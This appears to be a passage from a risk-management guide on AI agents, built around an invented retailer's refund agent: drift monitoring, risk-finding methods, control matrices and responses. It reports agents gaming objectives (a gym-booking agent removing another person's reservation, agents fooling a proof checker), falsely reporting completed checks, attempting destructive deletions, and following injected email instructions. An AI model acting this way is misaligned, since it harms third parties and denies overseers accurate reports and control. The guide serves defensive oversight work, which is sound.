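The retailer can't watch for all these causes directly, but it can watch their effects. Four measures are fairly easy to collect:

| Measure | Possible sign of drift | Harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | The agent pays more damage claims than it used to | The retailer sold a faulty batch of kettles |
| Tool use | The agent retries more payments or calls a tool it rarely used | The payment service had an outage |
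| Refusals and referrals | The agent passes fewer doubtful cases to employees | Staff clarified the refund policy |
| Cost per task | The agent takes more steps over similar requests | More customers are disputing decisions after Christmas |

An agent that is stuck on a subgoal spends money on steps that contribute little, so its cost per task may rise before any customer complains. This rise is easy to overlook because cost seems to be a matter for the finance team.

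Asking the agent about its goal is less reliable. Arike and colleagues found that agents' stated goals matched their drift scores fairly well. But in later tests by Menon and colleagues, some models identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it.

Real changes in workload cause many false alarms. Suppose the agent approves 90% of damage claims and 40% of requests from customers who changed their minds. If each type makes up half the workload, the overall approval rate is 65%. If a faulty batch raises the share of damage claims to 80%, the overall approval rate also rises to 80%, even though the agent treats each type as before. The retailer should therefore compare approval rates within each type of request.

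Splitting the data produces smaller groups, whose rates vary more by chance. If the approval rate is 65%, chance alone will usually move the daily rate by up to two percentage points either way with 2,000 requests a day, and by up to about 21 points with 20 requests a day. For rare types of request, a weekly or monthly comparison makes more sense.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) points out that an agent whose performance declines over time may have accumulated bad memories, received different requests, or both. One way to separate these causes is to give the same requests to a copy of the agent with an empty memory. If the copy does just as badly, memory is probably not the cause.

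All these comparisons need a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. If the retailer compares each week with the week before, it will notice a sudden change but may miss a slow one, because the baseline changes with the agent. A fixed baseline from the time of approval reveals slow drift, but it becomes less relevant as products and customers change. The retailer should probably keep both. It also needs a new baseline after a model update. *Recursive Governance* warns that comparing a new model with an old model's baseline can produce false alarms or, worse, a false sense of security.

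### Pinning, retesting and notice

Version pinning means asking the provider for one named version of a model instead of whichever is newest. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial control systems, recommends also recording the version with every decision. If wrong refunds begin on a Tuesday, the retailer can then check whether the model changed that day.

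Pinning lasts only until the provider retires the version. The tutorial also warns that cloud models may change without notice even when they have version numbers. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next day. The researchers suspect a silent change by the provider, although a single failure could also be due to chance. Pinning applies only to the model, so the agent's memory, data and tools can still change.

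Retesting on a fixed set of tasks covers more of these changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact set of important cases and past failures, which runs automatically whenever the model, the instructions or the main documents change. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for comparing two versions:

Drift between versions = test requests with a different outcome ÷ all test requests

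For the refund agent, the outcomes might be "pay", "refuse" and "pass to an employee". If 20 of 500 test requests get a different outcome after an update, the drift is 4%. Some of these changes may correct old mistakes, but somebody should read all 20 cases. The retailer should also run the old version twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 3% of them, the update may have changed very little.

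The measure doesn't detect changes that leave the type of outcome the same, such as a refund of the wrong amount, so the retailer must check amounts separately. A fixed set of test cases also goes out of date, and *RADE* recommends adding new cases as conditions change. Short tests won't show whether the agent loses instructions during long tasks, and tests with an empty memory won't show how months of stored cases have affected its behaviour. At least some tests should therefore be long and use a copy of the agent's current memory.

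A notice clause requires the supplier to announce changes in advance. It is most useful if it also gives the retailer time to test the new version while the old one is still available, and the right to go back. It doesn't replace regular retesting, because the retailer can't tell from a notice how a change will affect refunds, and a supplier that builds on another company's model may learn of a change no earlier than its customers do.

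## Finding risks that the register does not list

The risk function and the business owner can find unlisted risks by reading checklists that other organisations have published, working through everything the agent can do, or asking how each of its actions could cause harm. These methods overlap, but each reveals some risks that the others miss. Rating the register's existing entries again will not reveal unlisted risks.

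### Published checklists

A checklist is the easiest place to start because somebody else has already collected the risks, but choosing one is difficult. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist. MIT's AI Risk Repository alone lists more than 1,700 risks, too many to consider for every agent.

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its "Five Eyes" intelligence partners is more manageable. It sorts agents' security risks into five categories. The questions about the refund agent are invented.

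| Category | What it covers | Question for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | Excessive access, and attackers who use an agent's identity | Could a customer get the agent to do something that the customer could not do directly? |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts | If IT withdraws a permission at noon, when does the agent lose it? |
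| Behaviour | Shortcuts, deception and actions that nobody expected | Could the agent cut waiting times without helping customers? |
| Structural | Failures that spread through connected agents, tools and suppliers | If the courier's system returns a wrong answer, what else relies on it? |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace or explain | Could an employee work out from the records why the agent paid a claim? |

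Few retailers would think of the noon question without help. An agent may store the result of a permission check and keep relying on it, so withdrawing the permission may have no immediate effect.

The guidance is about cyber security and mentions bias only in passing, so the retailer probably wouldn't think to ask, after reading it, whether the agent is less generous to customers who write poor English.

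OWASP, a community of software security practitioners, publishes another short list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It includes hijacked goals, misuse of tools and poisoned memory. Organisations can also use the Berkeley profile, a set of risk-management standards for agents from the University of California.

Even the best list has large gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents. OWASP's work on agents scored highest, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, compared with 48.7% for the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. But OWASP's work gave little or no guidance on about 67 threats, and offered direct and specific measures for only 14.5% of the full list. These percentages depend on the study's own list of threats, but they suggest starting with a checklist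 written for agents.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the Eticas list of risks with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. For agentic AI, they found a close match in five frameworks, a weaker match in the EU AI Act and the NIST framework, and no match in the other 11. They attribute the gap to timing, since every binding framework they compared dates from before or around the time agents became common.

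This comparison has some weaknesses. The text names only four frameworks with direct coverage and says they all date from 2025 or later, but the fifth close match, AIR 2024, is older. Several of the 18 frameworks deal with a single other subject, such as privacy or bias, so nobody would expect them to cover agents. Eticas, which sells AI audits, had its own auditors do the matching by hand. Still, the comparison found no match in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, so a company that built its risk register from that standard shouldn't assume that the register covers agents.

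A published checklist also describes agents in general, so it will not include the conflict between the retailer's instruction to reduce waiting times and its refund policy.

### What the agent is able to do

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, starts with the particular agent. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, divide an agent system into three kinds of element:

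- **Components** are the model, instructions, tools and memory.
- **Design** is how agents connect, what each may access and how people monitor them.
- **Capabilities** are the kinds of action that the system can take by itself, such as running code or paying money.

The framework's main idea is to emphasise capabilities. Khoo and colleagues argue that a list of tools is too detailed, because several search tools may do the same job and one tool can do many. Capabilities are also easier for people without technical training to discuss.

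The team takes each element and asks how it could fail. The agent itself may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool or resource may malfunction. The team then asks what harm would follow, using nine categories that range from data breaches to danger to users. Here are some results for two of the refund agent's capabilities:

| What fails | Business transactions | Official communication |
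| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | It refunds the wrong order | It tells a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use |
| An outsider manipulates it | It pays a false claim | It confirms in writing that a fraudster's fake receipt is genuine |
| A tool or resource | The payment service pays but reports an error, so the agent pays again | The order database supplies another customer's address, and the agent includes it in a reply |

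This method can find risks like the advice about the cracked kettle. A register for refunds probably doesn't list injury, because refunds are about money. But a customer may well ask whether she can use the kettle until her replacement arrives, and the agent can answer.

The framework has 20 elements, three kinds of failure and nine kinds of harm, which makes 540 combinations. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that many of these make no sense, and a team can dismiss those quickly. The researchers also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or an industry case supports. This would shorten the register, but it could also remove the newest risks, which have no cases yet. It might be better to keep the unsupported risks on a separate list and review them whenever the agent's card changes.

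The method can also miss harm that arises only from the combination or order of several ordinary actions, because it considers elements mostly one at a time.

### How each action could be unsafe

Safety engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in fields such as aviation and self-driving cars. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, each sending commands to a process and receiving feedback from it. The analyst then looks for commands that would be unsafe and for reasons why a controller might send them. STPA doesn't assume that accidents begin with a broken part. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for agents because agents' security risks often come from interactions between components.

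Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to an imaginary calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. The agent can list events, change events and send emails, using a separate tool for each. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague concerned. The email discloses the medical appointment, even though there is no attacker and every tool works properly.

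The analysis begins with the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a possible loss. The team identifies behaviour that would cause that loss, such as including private details in an email, and writes a requirement that forbids it. Other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so the team also requires the agent to tell them about every change.

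Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule blocks private data from entering an email unless the user agrees. Another requires one email to each attendee after every change. In a mathematical model of the system, an automated search found leaks without the rules and none with them. The paper is a five-page proposal, and the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent, but their steps are clear enough for a retailer to follow.

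For the individual actions, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a useful list of questions. The analyst asks what would happen if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For the action "pay a refund", the answers might be:

| Problem | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Absent | The agent promises a refund but never pays it |
| Incorrect | The agent pays the wrong amount |
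| Mistimed | The agent pays after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge |
| Out of sequence | The agent pays before it checks whether the order exists |
| Prolonged | The retailer tells the agent to refund one faulty batch without evidence, and it does the same for later batches |
| Stopped early | The agent refunds one of two broken items and closes the ticket |

The next step is to ask why each problem might occur. Suppose a customer complains to her bank, which takes the money back from the retailer. The bank's notice goes to the finance department, while the agent sees only the order record, which still shows a completed payment. The agent then issues a refund, so the customer gets her money back twice. Its decision is reasonable given what it can see, so better instructions wouldn't help much. The retailer needs to send the bank's notices to the payment system, which can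 then block the refund.

A checklist probably wouldn't include this problem, and the capability analysis might miss it too, since no component has malfunctioned. The disadvantage of STPA is that it takes time, because somebody has to understand how refunds, bank reversals and tickets interact, and repeat the questions for each action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found AI models effective at working through the list systematically, which leaves people to review the results.

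STPA also depends on the actions and losses that the team writes down at the start. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with a specific task, because it's hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

### Which method to use

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | Sensible use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published checklist | Problems that other organisations or researchers have already met | Conflicts between one company's own goals and rules | Every agent |
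| Capability analysis | Harm outside the agent's stated purpose | Omissions, bad timing and missing information | Every agent that can change something or contact outsiders |
| STPA | Harm from the order, timing or combination of ordinary actions | Actions that nobody listed | Actions that are costly or hard to reverse |

Capability analysis should come before STPA because it supplies the list of actions. For the refund agent, the retailer might apply STPA to paying refunds and sending messages and skip it for reading order records, where the main concern is access.

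### What developers notice

Developers often look for risks without any of these methods. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who had all worked on risks in agents. Each developer completed a questionnaire, ranked five risks to their product and drew a diagram of one risk's causes, consequences and controls. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices, so they relied largely on their own judgement.

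The most common concern was inaccuracy, which 19 developers raised. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal information or intellectual property. Only eight mentioned that an agent might break its own rules.

Developers ranked risks mainly by how much they threatened the product's success, for example through poor performance or lost customers. They gave little attention to wider harms such as job losses. Lee and colleagues say developers also gave little attention to users' privacy, but this seems slightly overstated because 14 developers had raised the risk of leaks.

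The developers often addressed the risks by limiting their agents' autonomy. Fifteen replaced some of the agent's choices with fixed actions or responses, and seven asked users to approve or revise what it did. Fourteen added checks on the agent's work, often by another AI model. But 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent, in many cases because the controls also relied on AI. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks in components that they considered outside their role or that other teams had built.

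The study covers one company and relies on what developers said about their own work. It also recruited people with experience of addressing risks, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of them. The counts are of people who raised a subject in an interview, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs. The results are a reason for the retailer to include customer service staff in the search, because its supplier's developers will probably mention wrong refunds but may not think of the customer with the cracked kettle.

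### Objectives pursued in unintended ways

Four kinds of risk are likely to be missing from an older register. One is that an agent achieves its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls specification gaming.

In an Australian case from August 2026, for example, a man identified as Andrew asked OpenClaw, the assistant from the inbox incident, to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months in advance (several weeks, according to another account). Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, also asked whether the agent could move him up.

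*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) includes the agent's reply. The agent had discovered that the gym's system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It "tested" this on the person at the top of the list, who lost their place, and Andrew moved from fourth to third. The day after ABC News reported the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice classing it as specification gaming. According to the notice, Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it.

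Andrew asked a question, and the agent apparently treated it as permission to try. A human assistant would probably have realised that the place belonged to somebody else. The notice relies on the ABC's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. A single case also can't show how often agents do this.

The retailer can look for similar problems by asking, for each target on an agent's card, how the agent could most easily meet it without doing the job. The refund agent could reduce waiting times by paying doubtful claims, closing tickets early or telling customers to contact the courier. If a target has several easy shortcuts, the retailer should measure something else as well, such as how many customers write again about the same problem.

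### Unexpected use of tools

The gym agent also used a function that its user presumably didn't know existed. The gym may have assumed that customers would use only the buttons in its app. That assumption is fairly safe for people, because few of them examine how a booking system works, but an agent can do so in minutes.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent's environment allowed an action outside the agent's approved scope to take effect. This is another reason to check an agent's permissions as well as its purpose. The proportion is probably inflated, because attempts that a control blocks are much less likely to be reported.

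Agents can also choose the wrong tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents select tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. An agent may also combine tools in a sequence that nobody foresaw. One of the IBM developers reported that a security team had caught an IT agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

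Customers' agents can create the same risk, and the retailer's inventory doesn't list them. Suppose the returns page accepts any order number without checking who placed the order. A customer's agent might discover this while trying to speed up a refund, and then claim money for a stranger's purchase. The directorate's notice on the gym case advises companies with online services to expect agents to find and exploit such flaws quickly and at scale. This applies even to a company that uses no agents itself.

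### Failures between agents

Two agents can cause harm together even if each does its job correctly, as when one promises refunds that another blocks. They can also pass on errors. In one of the directorate's scenarios, agents produce false information after a partial failure, and other agents accept it as true. At the retailer, an agent that can't reach the courier's system might guess that a parcel has arrived. The refund agent would then reject the customer's claim, and a third agent would report the complaint as resolved.

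Bad methods can spread as well. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could fool the automatic checker by changing what the symbols in a theorem meant. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, so other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

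The strength of this effect is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents seem to have spread cheating through a message board, but it cautions that they would have been unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged existing behaviour more than they changed it.

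The experiment is still a useful warning for a retailer whose agents share a library of past cases. The library may record the refund agent's "faulty goods" trick as a success, and an agent that handles exchanges could copy it. An employee should review cases before other agents can use them. Checking only whether the payment went through would help the trick spread.

To find these risks, the team can draw a line between every pair of agents that exchange messages, files or stored cases, and ask for each line what the receiving agent accepts without checking. Five agents form at most ten pairs, but 20 agents form up to 190, so a large company will have to begin with the agents that can make payments or change records.

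### Poor work that the agent does not disclose

The register almost certainly has an entry for poor work, but it is a different problem if the agent's report hides a mistake. The refund agent might be instructed to check the courier's records before rejecting a claim for a missing parcel. If it skips the check and writes "courier records checked", a supervisor who reads the ticket will think the claim was handled properly.

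The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can take actions "that humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive". Some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and an agent may conceal a security flaw it has found. Agents may also behave better when a test seems to be under way. The guidance gives no figures for how common any of this is. The false claims of completion that Sediqin and colleagues confirmed are better evidence that agents' reports can be wrong.

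The retailer needs to know which of the agent's statements it can compare with another record, but it doesn't need to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Suppose the agent writes "courier records checked" on 300 tickets in a day, and each check requires a separate request to the courier. If the courier's system received only 240 requests that day, at least 60 of the statements are false. The directorate similarly recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs.

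Some poor work leaves no such trace. A log can show that the agent opened a photograph of a broken kettle, but not whether it assessed the damage properly. The team should list every judgement of this kind, because the retailer can check it only by having somebody else look at the same evidence.

### Are these risks really new?

Experts disagree about how new the risks from AI agents are. In its framework for Singapore, IMDA treats the risks as familiar and only their sources as new, while Evans and colleagues call some of them novel. Khoo and colleagues also write of "novel risks", although their publication, like IMDA's, comes from Singapore's public sector.

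The IBM study identified ten risks of agents through interviews. IBM's own catalogue of AI risks did not fully cover three of them: agents that break their rules, accumulating errors and accumulating delays. But any IT department would recognise errors and delays, so a risk can be missing from a catalogue without being especially novel.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a risk. Agents have added very few new risks if a risk is a kind of harm, such as lost money, leaked data or an injured customer. But a risk can also mean an event that somebody must prevent, and an agent removing a stranger from a waiting list is a new event for most organisations. The second definition is more useful for this mapping because a risk register has to connect events with owners and controls.

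A simple test is to ask whether an existing register entry, owner and control could handle the risk with only its ratings changed. If they could, the risk is an amplified one. Otherwise, it needs a new entry. The answers depend on the company's register, and these are invented:

| Candidate risk | Closest existing entry, owner and control | Could they handle it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
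| The refund agent pays doubtful claims to reduce waiting times | Careless refunds; head of customer service; review of a sample | Yes, with a higher likelihood | Amplified |
| A customer's agent exploits a flaw in the returns page | Attacks on the website; head of IT security; security testing | Yes, with a higher likelihood and speed | Amplified |
| The refund agent exploits a flaw in the courier's system | Attacks on the retailer's systems; head of IT security; blocks on incoming traffic | No, because the retailer's own agent is the attacker | New |
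| The refund agent says a cracked kettle is safe | Bad advice from shop staff; head of stores; staff training | No, because the training doesn't reach the agent | New |
| The refund agent reports a check that it did not make | False records by employees; head of HR; disciplinary interviews | No, because HR doesn't manage the agent and can't discipline it | New |

In this test, "handle" means that the entry describes the event, the owner accepts responsibility for it and the control is designed to cover it. This definition does not require the control to act quickly enough, so the payment agent's double payments still count as an amplified risk.

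The test can miss a risk if the register is vague, because an entry such as "operational failure" can seem to cover almost anything. The risk function should ask the owner to explain how the control would stop or reveal this particular event, and add a new entry if the owner can't.

An organisation can add a new entry to its existing register without setting up a separate system for managing AI risk. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to deal with AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, and the same approach should work for the register. The risk from the cracked kettle can be listed with the other product safety risks, as long as somebody who understands product safety agrees to own that risk.

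## Matching risks to controls and deciding what to do

A risk can be in the register with a control listed beside it and still be a control gap. To find such cases, the team builds a matrix with a row for each risk scenario and a column for each existing control, then considers every pairing. This takes longer than filling in the register's usual "controls" box, but the team can dismiss many pairings in seconds.

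### Building the matrix

Each row should describe an event, because a heading such as "fraud" is too vague to compare with a control. Khoo and colleagues recommend wording risks consistently, so that each entry names a part of the system, a way it can fail and the harm that follows. At the retailer, "prompt injection" might become "The agent follows instructions in a customer's email and pays a false claim or discloses another customer's data".

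The columns should include only controls that operate today, since a planned control may never be implemented. They should also include any policy that the register lists as a control, because this shows which risks have only a policy to control them.

The team then asks five questions about each pairing:

| Question | Example of a bad answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does the control apply to the agent? | The control is a training course for refund clerks |
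| Would this event trigger it? | The control checks single payments, and the agent makes two small ones |
| Would it act in time? | The accountant finds the error a month after the money has gone |
| Can the agent proceed regardless? | The agent has another tool that can make the same payment |
| Is there evidence that it works? | Nobody can produce a record of a payment that the control blocked |

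These questions synthesise the guidance and incidents described so far and do not come from a published standard. The first is a short version of the assumption test. The first four are about a control's design, and the last is about its operation.

The fourth question needs a different reading for detective controls such as audits, because an agent can always act before the audit happens. The team should instead ask whether the agent could keep its action out of the records the auditor reads. It could if the auditor relies on the agent's notes rather than the payment system's log.

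The answers lead to one of three ratings:

- **Covered:** the control applies, the event triggers it, it acts soon enough to keep the harm within the accepted limit, the agent can't get round it, and there is evidence that it works.
- **Partly covered:** the control would prevent, reveal or limit some of the harm, but it fails at least one question.
- **Uncovered:** the control would make no real difference.

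A risk is covered if at least one control fully covers it. If every control covers it only partly, the risk remains a control gap until somebody shows that the controls together keep the harm within the accepted limit. The exception is a control that fails only the question about evidence. It may work well, so the team should test it before paying for another.

### The refund agent's matrix

Suppose the retailer has confirmed that its payment system enforces the approval required above $200. Supervisors have stopped their Friday review because the agent issues too many refunds to read, and an auditor checks a sample of payments once a month instead. In the matrix below, "No" means the control does not cover the risk.

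| Risk scenario | Refund policy | Approval above $200 | Monthly audit sample | Quarterly access review | Software change approval | Annual supplier check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent splits a refund to stay under $200 | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| The agent closes tickets to cut waiting time | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| A model update makes the agent pay wrong claims | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
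| The agent follows instructions in a customer's email | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| A second agent pays the same refund again | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

**Split refunds.** Two payments of $175 don't trigger the approval, though it seems to be the obvious control for this risk. The audit might find them, but an auditor who draws one of the payments will see an ordinary refund unless she opens the order's full payment history. If she picks one payment in a hundred at random, her chance of drawing both halves of a particular split is one in 10,000. Sampling orders and checking every payment on each would be better.

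**Closed tickets.** No control covers this risk even partly. The auditor samples payments, so a ticket that the agent closes without paying never enters the sample. The access review will confirm only that the agent is allowed to close tickets. The retailer's main sign of trouble would be customers writing again, but some customers will give up instead.

**Model update.** Despite its name, software change approval doesn't cover this risk, because the provider makes the change and nobody at the retailer files a change request. The approval required for payments above $200 could stop some of the wrong payments, but most payment requests must be below that amount because they average $80.

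**Instructions in an email.** Three controls partly cover this risk, more than for any other risk, but coverage is still poor. The approval could block a large payment, the audit might later find a smaller one, and the access review might already have removed a permission an attacker could use. But the agent could still put another customer's address in its reply. The team should split the row into one for false payments and one for disclosed data, so that controls on payments don't make the data look safer than it is.

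A customer might email about her kettle and also complain through the website's chat window, where a second agent pays her another $80. An employee would see this payment only if it were above $200. The access review wouldn't catch the duplicate because it examines each agent's account separately, and both agents need permission to pay refunds.

Three columns contain no useful control for any of these risks. Software change approval still works for changes the retailer makes itself, though, and the supplier check might reveal that a supplier is close to bankruptcy. The retailer should keep both, but stop listing them beside these five risks.

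The matrix also makes the retailer look worse protected than it is overall, because the team chose risks it already suspected. The approval would cover a single false claim for $500, provided the records show that employees do reject such claims.

Business owners will tend to rate their own controls generously, so each cell should include a one-sentence reason for the rating. The risk function can challenge that reason by asking for a time when the control stopped or revealed a similar event.

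### What a late control costs

The easiest way to answer the question about time is to calculate the money lost. If a model update makes the agent wrongly pay 5% of its 2,000 daily requests, that is 100 wrong payments a day. At $80 each, the retailer loses $8,000 a day.

- If the retailer finds and fixes the fault after 30 days, it has lost $240,000.
- If it does so after one day, it has lost $8,000.

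The 30-day figure applies when the update arrives just after a monthly audit. If updates arrive at random times, the average wait for the next audit is about 15 days, which would cost the retailer $120,000. Both figures hold only if the next sample reveals the fault and the retailer recovers none of the money. They exclude any genuine claims that the updated agent wrongly refuses.

The same calculation, done backwards, shows how fast a control has to be:

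Days available = accepted loss ÷ loss per day

For example, if the board would accept a loss of $40,000 from a single fault, the retailer has five days to contain this one. The monthly audit is then too slow, even with a more careful auditor or a larger sample.

A daily check would save up to $232,000 each time such a fault occurred. Nobody knows how often that will be, but the retailer can work out how often it would have to happen to justify the check. A check costing $10,000 a year would pay for itself if a fault this large occurred at least once every 23 years.

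### Why partial controls cannot simply be multiplied

When two controls each cover a risk partly, it is tempting to multiply the shares they miss. If each misses 10% of wrong refunds, then together they should miss only 1%. This is correct only if the controls fail independently. The general rule is:

Share that both miss = share the first misses × share of *those* that the second also misses

Here is the effect on the 100 wrong refunds a day from the faulty update:

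| How the two controls fail | Share that both miss | Wrong refunds missed each day | Loss each day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 10% × 10% = 1% | 1 | $80 |
| The second misses half of what the first misses | 10% × 50% = 5% | 5 | $400 |
| On the same cases | 10% × 100% = 10% | 10 | $800 |

At worst, the second control adds nothing. At best, the two controls never fail on the same case, so together they miss nothing, which is better than if their failures were independent. The retailer should therefore prefer a second control that works differently from the first, even if it is slightly less accurate on its own.

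Controls often fail together because they depend on the same thing. Suppose the retailer adds a weekly report of all refunds above $200 to help the employees who approve them. A refund split into smaller amounts would avoid both the approval and the report, because both apply only above $200. Similarly, if the order record doesn't show that a customer's bank has already returned her money, an employee and an automatic check that both rely on the record will make the same mistake.

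The matrix can help find such cases. For each cell marked "partly", the team writes down why the control might fail. If two controls in the same row might fail for the same reason, the team should treat them as a single control. To estimate the real overlap, the team has to run both controls on the same test cases and count the cases that both miss.

Multiplication also leaves out how long errors continue before a control catches them. In the model update row, the approval may be excellent for large refunds, and the audit may be good at finding small wrong ones a month later. Even then, small wrong refunds can continue for a month.

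### Choosing a response

Once the team has found a gap, it can respond in six ways. Each has a drawback, often that the agent becomes less useful.

| Response | Example with the refund agent | What the retailer loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a permission | The agent can no longer close tickets by itself | Some tickets stay open longer |
| Add a technical limit | The payment system refuses a second refund for the same item | A few honest refunds fail and need an employee |
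| Require approval | An employee approves any refund that follows a rejection | Customers wait, and employees spend time on approvals |
| Extend a policy | The fraud policy covers agents and names who must investigate them | Very little, because the policy restrains nothing by itself |
| Accept the risk | The retailer tolerates up to a day of wrong refunds after an update | The money, if the event occurs |
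| Do not deploy | Clerks continue to issue refunds | All the benefit of the agent |

**Removing a permission** is the most reliable response, because it works whatever the agent attempts. It suits permissions the agent doesn't need. If the agent does need a permission, the retailer can often narrow it. For example, the agent could propose closing a ticket, and the ticket system could close it only when the customer confirms the problem is solved.

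**A technical limit** allows an action only within set bounds, and the choice of bounds determines which errors it catches. To catch split refunds, the payment system can require approval once refunds on an order total more than $200. That rule would miss a duplicate refund for an $80 kettle, since the total is only $160. A rule that refunds can't exceed the price of the order would catch the duplicate if the customer bought only the kettle, but not if the kettle was part of a $300 order. To catch it in both cases, the payment system has to count refunds for each item.

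A daily cap has a similar weakness. With 2,000 requests a day averaging $80, the retailer could cap refunds at $160,000 a day without interrupting the agent on an average day. The cap would prevent the extreme case of 2,000 refunds of $200, or $400,000. But it wouldn't stop the faulty update, because the agent could pay every request on an average day without exceeding the cap.

Software for setting such limits is becoming available. Khoo and colleagues point to two research projects, Progent and AgentSpec, which provide languages for writing rules about an agent's privileges and apply those rules while the agent runs. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft promotes two tools, ASSERT and Agent Control Specification, for testing agents against a company's internal policies and controlling them as they work.

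**Approval** is best for a small number of unusual cases, because employees can't check every refund. The retailer could require approval when a refund follows a rejection or when the order already has a refund. If 2% of requests met either condition, employees would review 40 a day, which would take about two hours at three minutes each. Evans and colleagues recommend a written oversight model that specifies which actions need approval and which need only monitoring.

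**Extending a policy** should never by itself improve a rating in the matrix, but it does give somebody the duty and authority to act. If the fraud policy covers only employees and contractors, the fraud team may have no clear authority to suspend an agent that pays false claims.

**Accepting a risk** is reasonable when the likely harm is small or a control would cost more than it saves. The record should state the largest loss the retailer expects, who accepted the risk and when the decision expires. Without an estimate of the loss, the retailer is ignoring the risk rather than accepting it. Accepting a risk also doesn't release the retailer from legal duties, such as protecting customers' data.

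**Not deploying the agent** is the right response when the harm would be serious and hard to reverse and no available control would prevent it. Often the retailer can compromise by having the agent assess each claim and a clerk make the payment. This keeps some of the benefit, though the retailer still needs clerks.

In any case, the retailer should keep some of the 50 clerks who used to issue refunds. Evans and colleagues call the ability to shut down an agent, with a back-up plan for serving customers, a critical overarching control. They add that stopping the agent shouldn't require specialised technical knowledge. If the retailer has dismissed all the clerks, managers will hesitate to stop a faulty agent because nobody can take over its work.

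Some risk will usually remain. Khoo and colleagues expect this residual risk to be significant even after an organisation has applied several controls, because the technology is changing quickly.

### Fixed limits

A company should decide in advance which actions no agent may take alone, whatever the expected benefit. These fixed limits are often called bright lines. Evans and colleagues suggest that boards begin by asking "What things won't we let AI agents do?" Their examples are decisions with significant legal or regulatory consequences, actions that affect vulnerable people, and transactions that are irreversible or above a set value.

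A fixed limit is useful because nobody can argue the agent out of it. If the refund agent could exceed $200 in "exceptional cases", fraudsters would claim that their cases were exceptional. But a fixed limit will sometimes block an action that everyone would have approved. For example, a customer with an obviously genuine claim for a $250 microwave may have to wait until Monday because no employee works on Sunday.

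A fixed limit also has to be something software can check, or it is only a policy. The $200 threshold is easy to check, but the agent can't reliably tell from an email whether a customer is vulnerable. The retailer could use simpler conditions instead, such as a note on the customer's account or any mention of an injury, and have software send those cases to an employee. This will miss some vulnerable customers, so the remaining risk still needs an entry in the register.

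Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, opened for consultation on 14 September 2026, describes how the company's own MAI models should behave and is a prominent example of fixed limits set by a developer. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code's red lines forbid the models to assist cyberattacks or mass harm, use deception to evade human oversight, or resist shutdown by authorised people. Neither users nor the businesses that deploy the models can override these limits. If a model delegates work to another agent, that agent must operate under limits at least as strict.

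Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes several clauses that are closer to the retailer's concerns. Content from emails, files, websites and other AI systems has no authority over a model by default. A model working autonomously must have an agreed stopping condition and needs new permission to continue past it. If a model can complete its task only by meaningfully violating the code of conduct, it should fail the task. This also makes the model less useful, and Hennis advises telling service desk staff about this behaviour before users encounter it.

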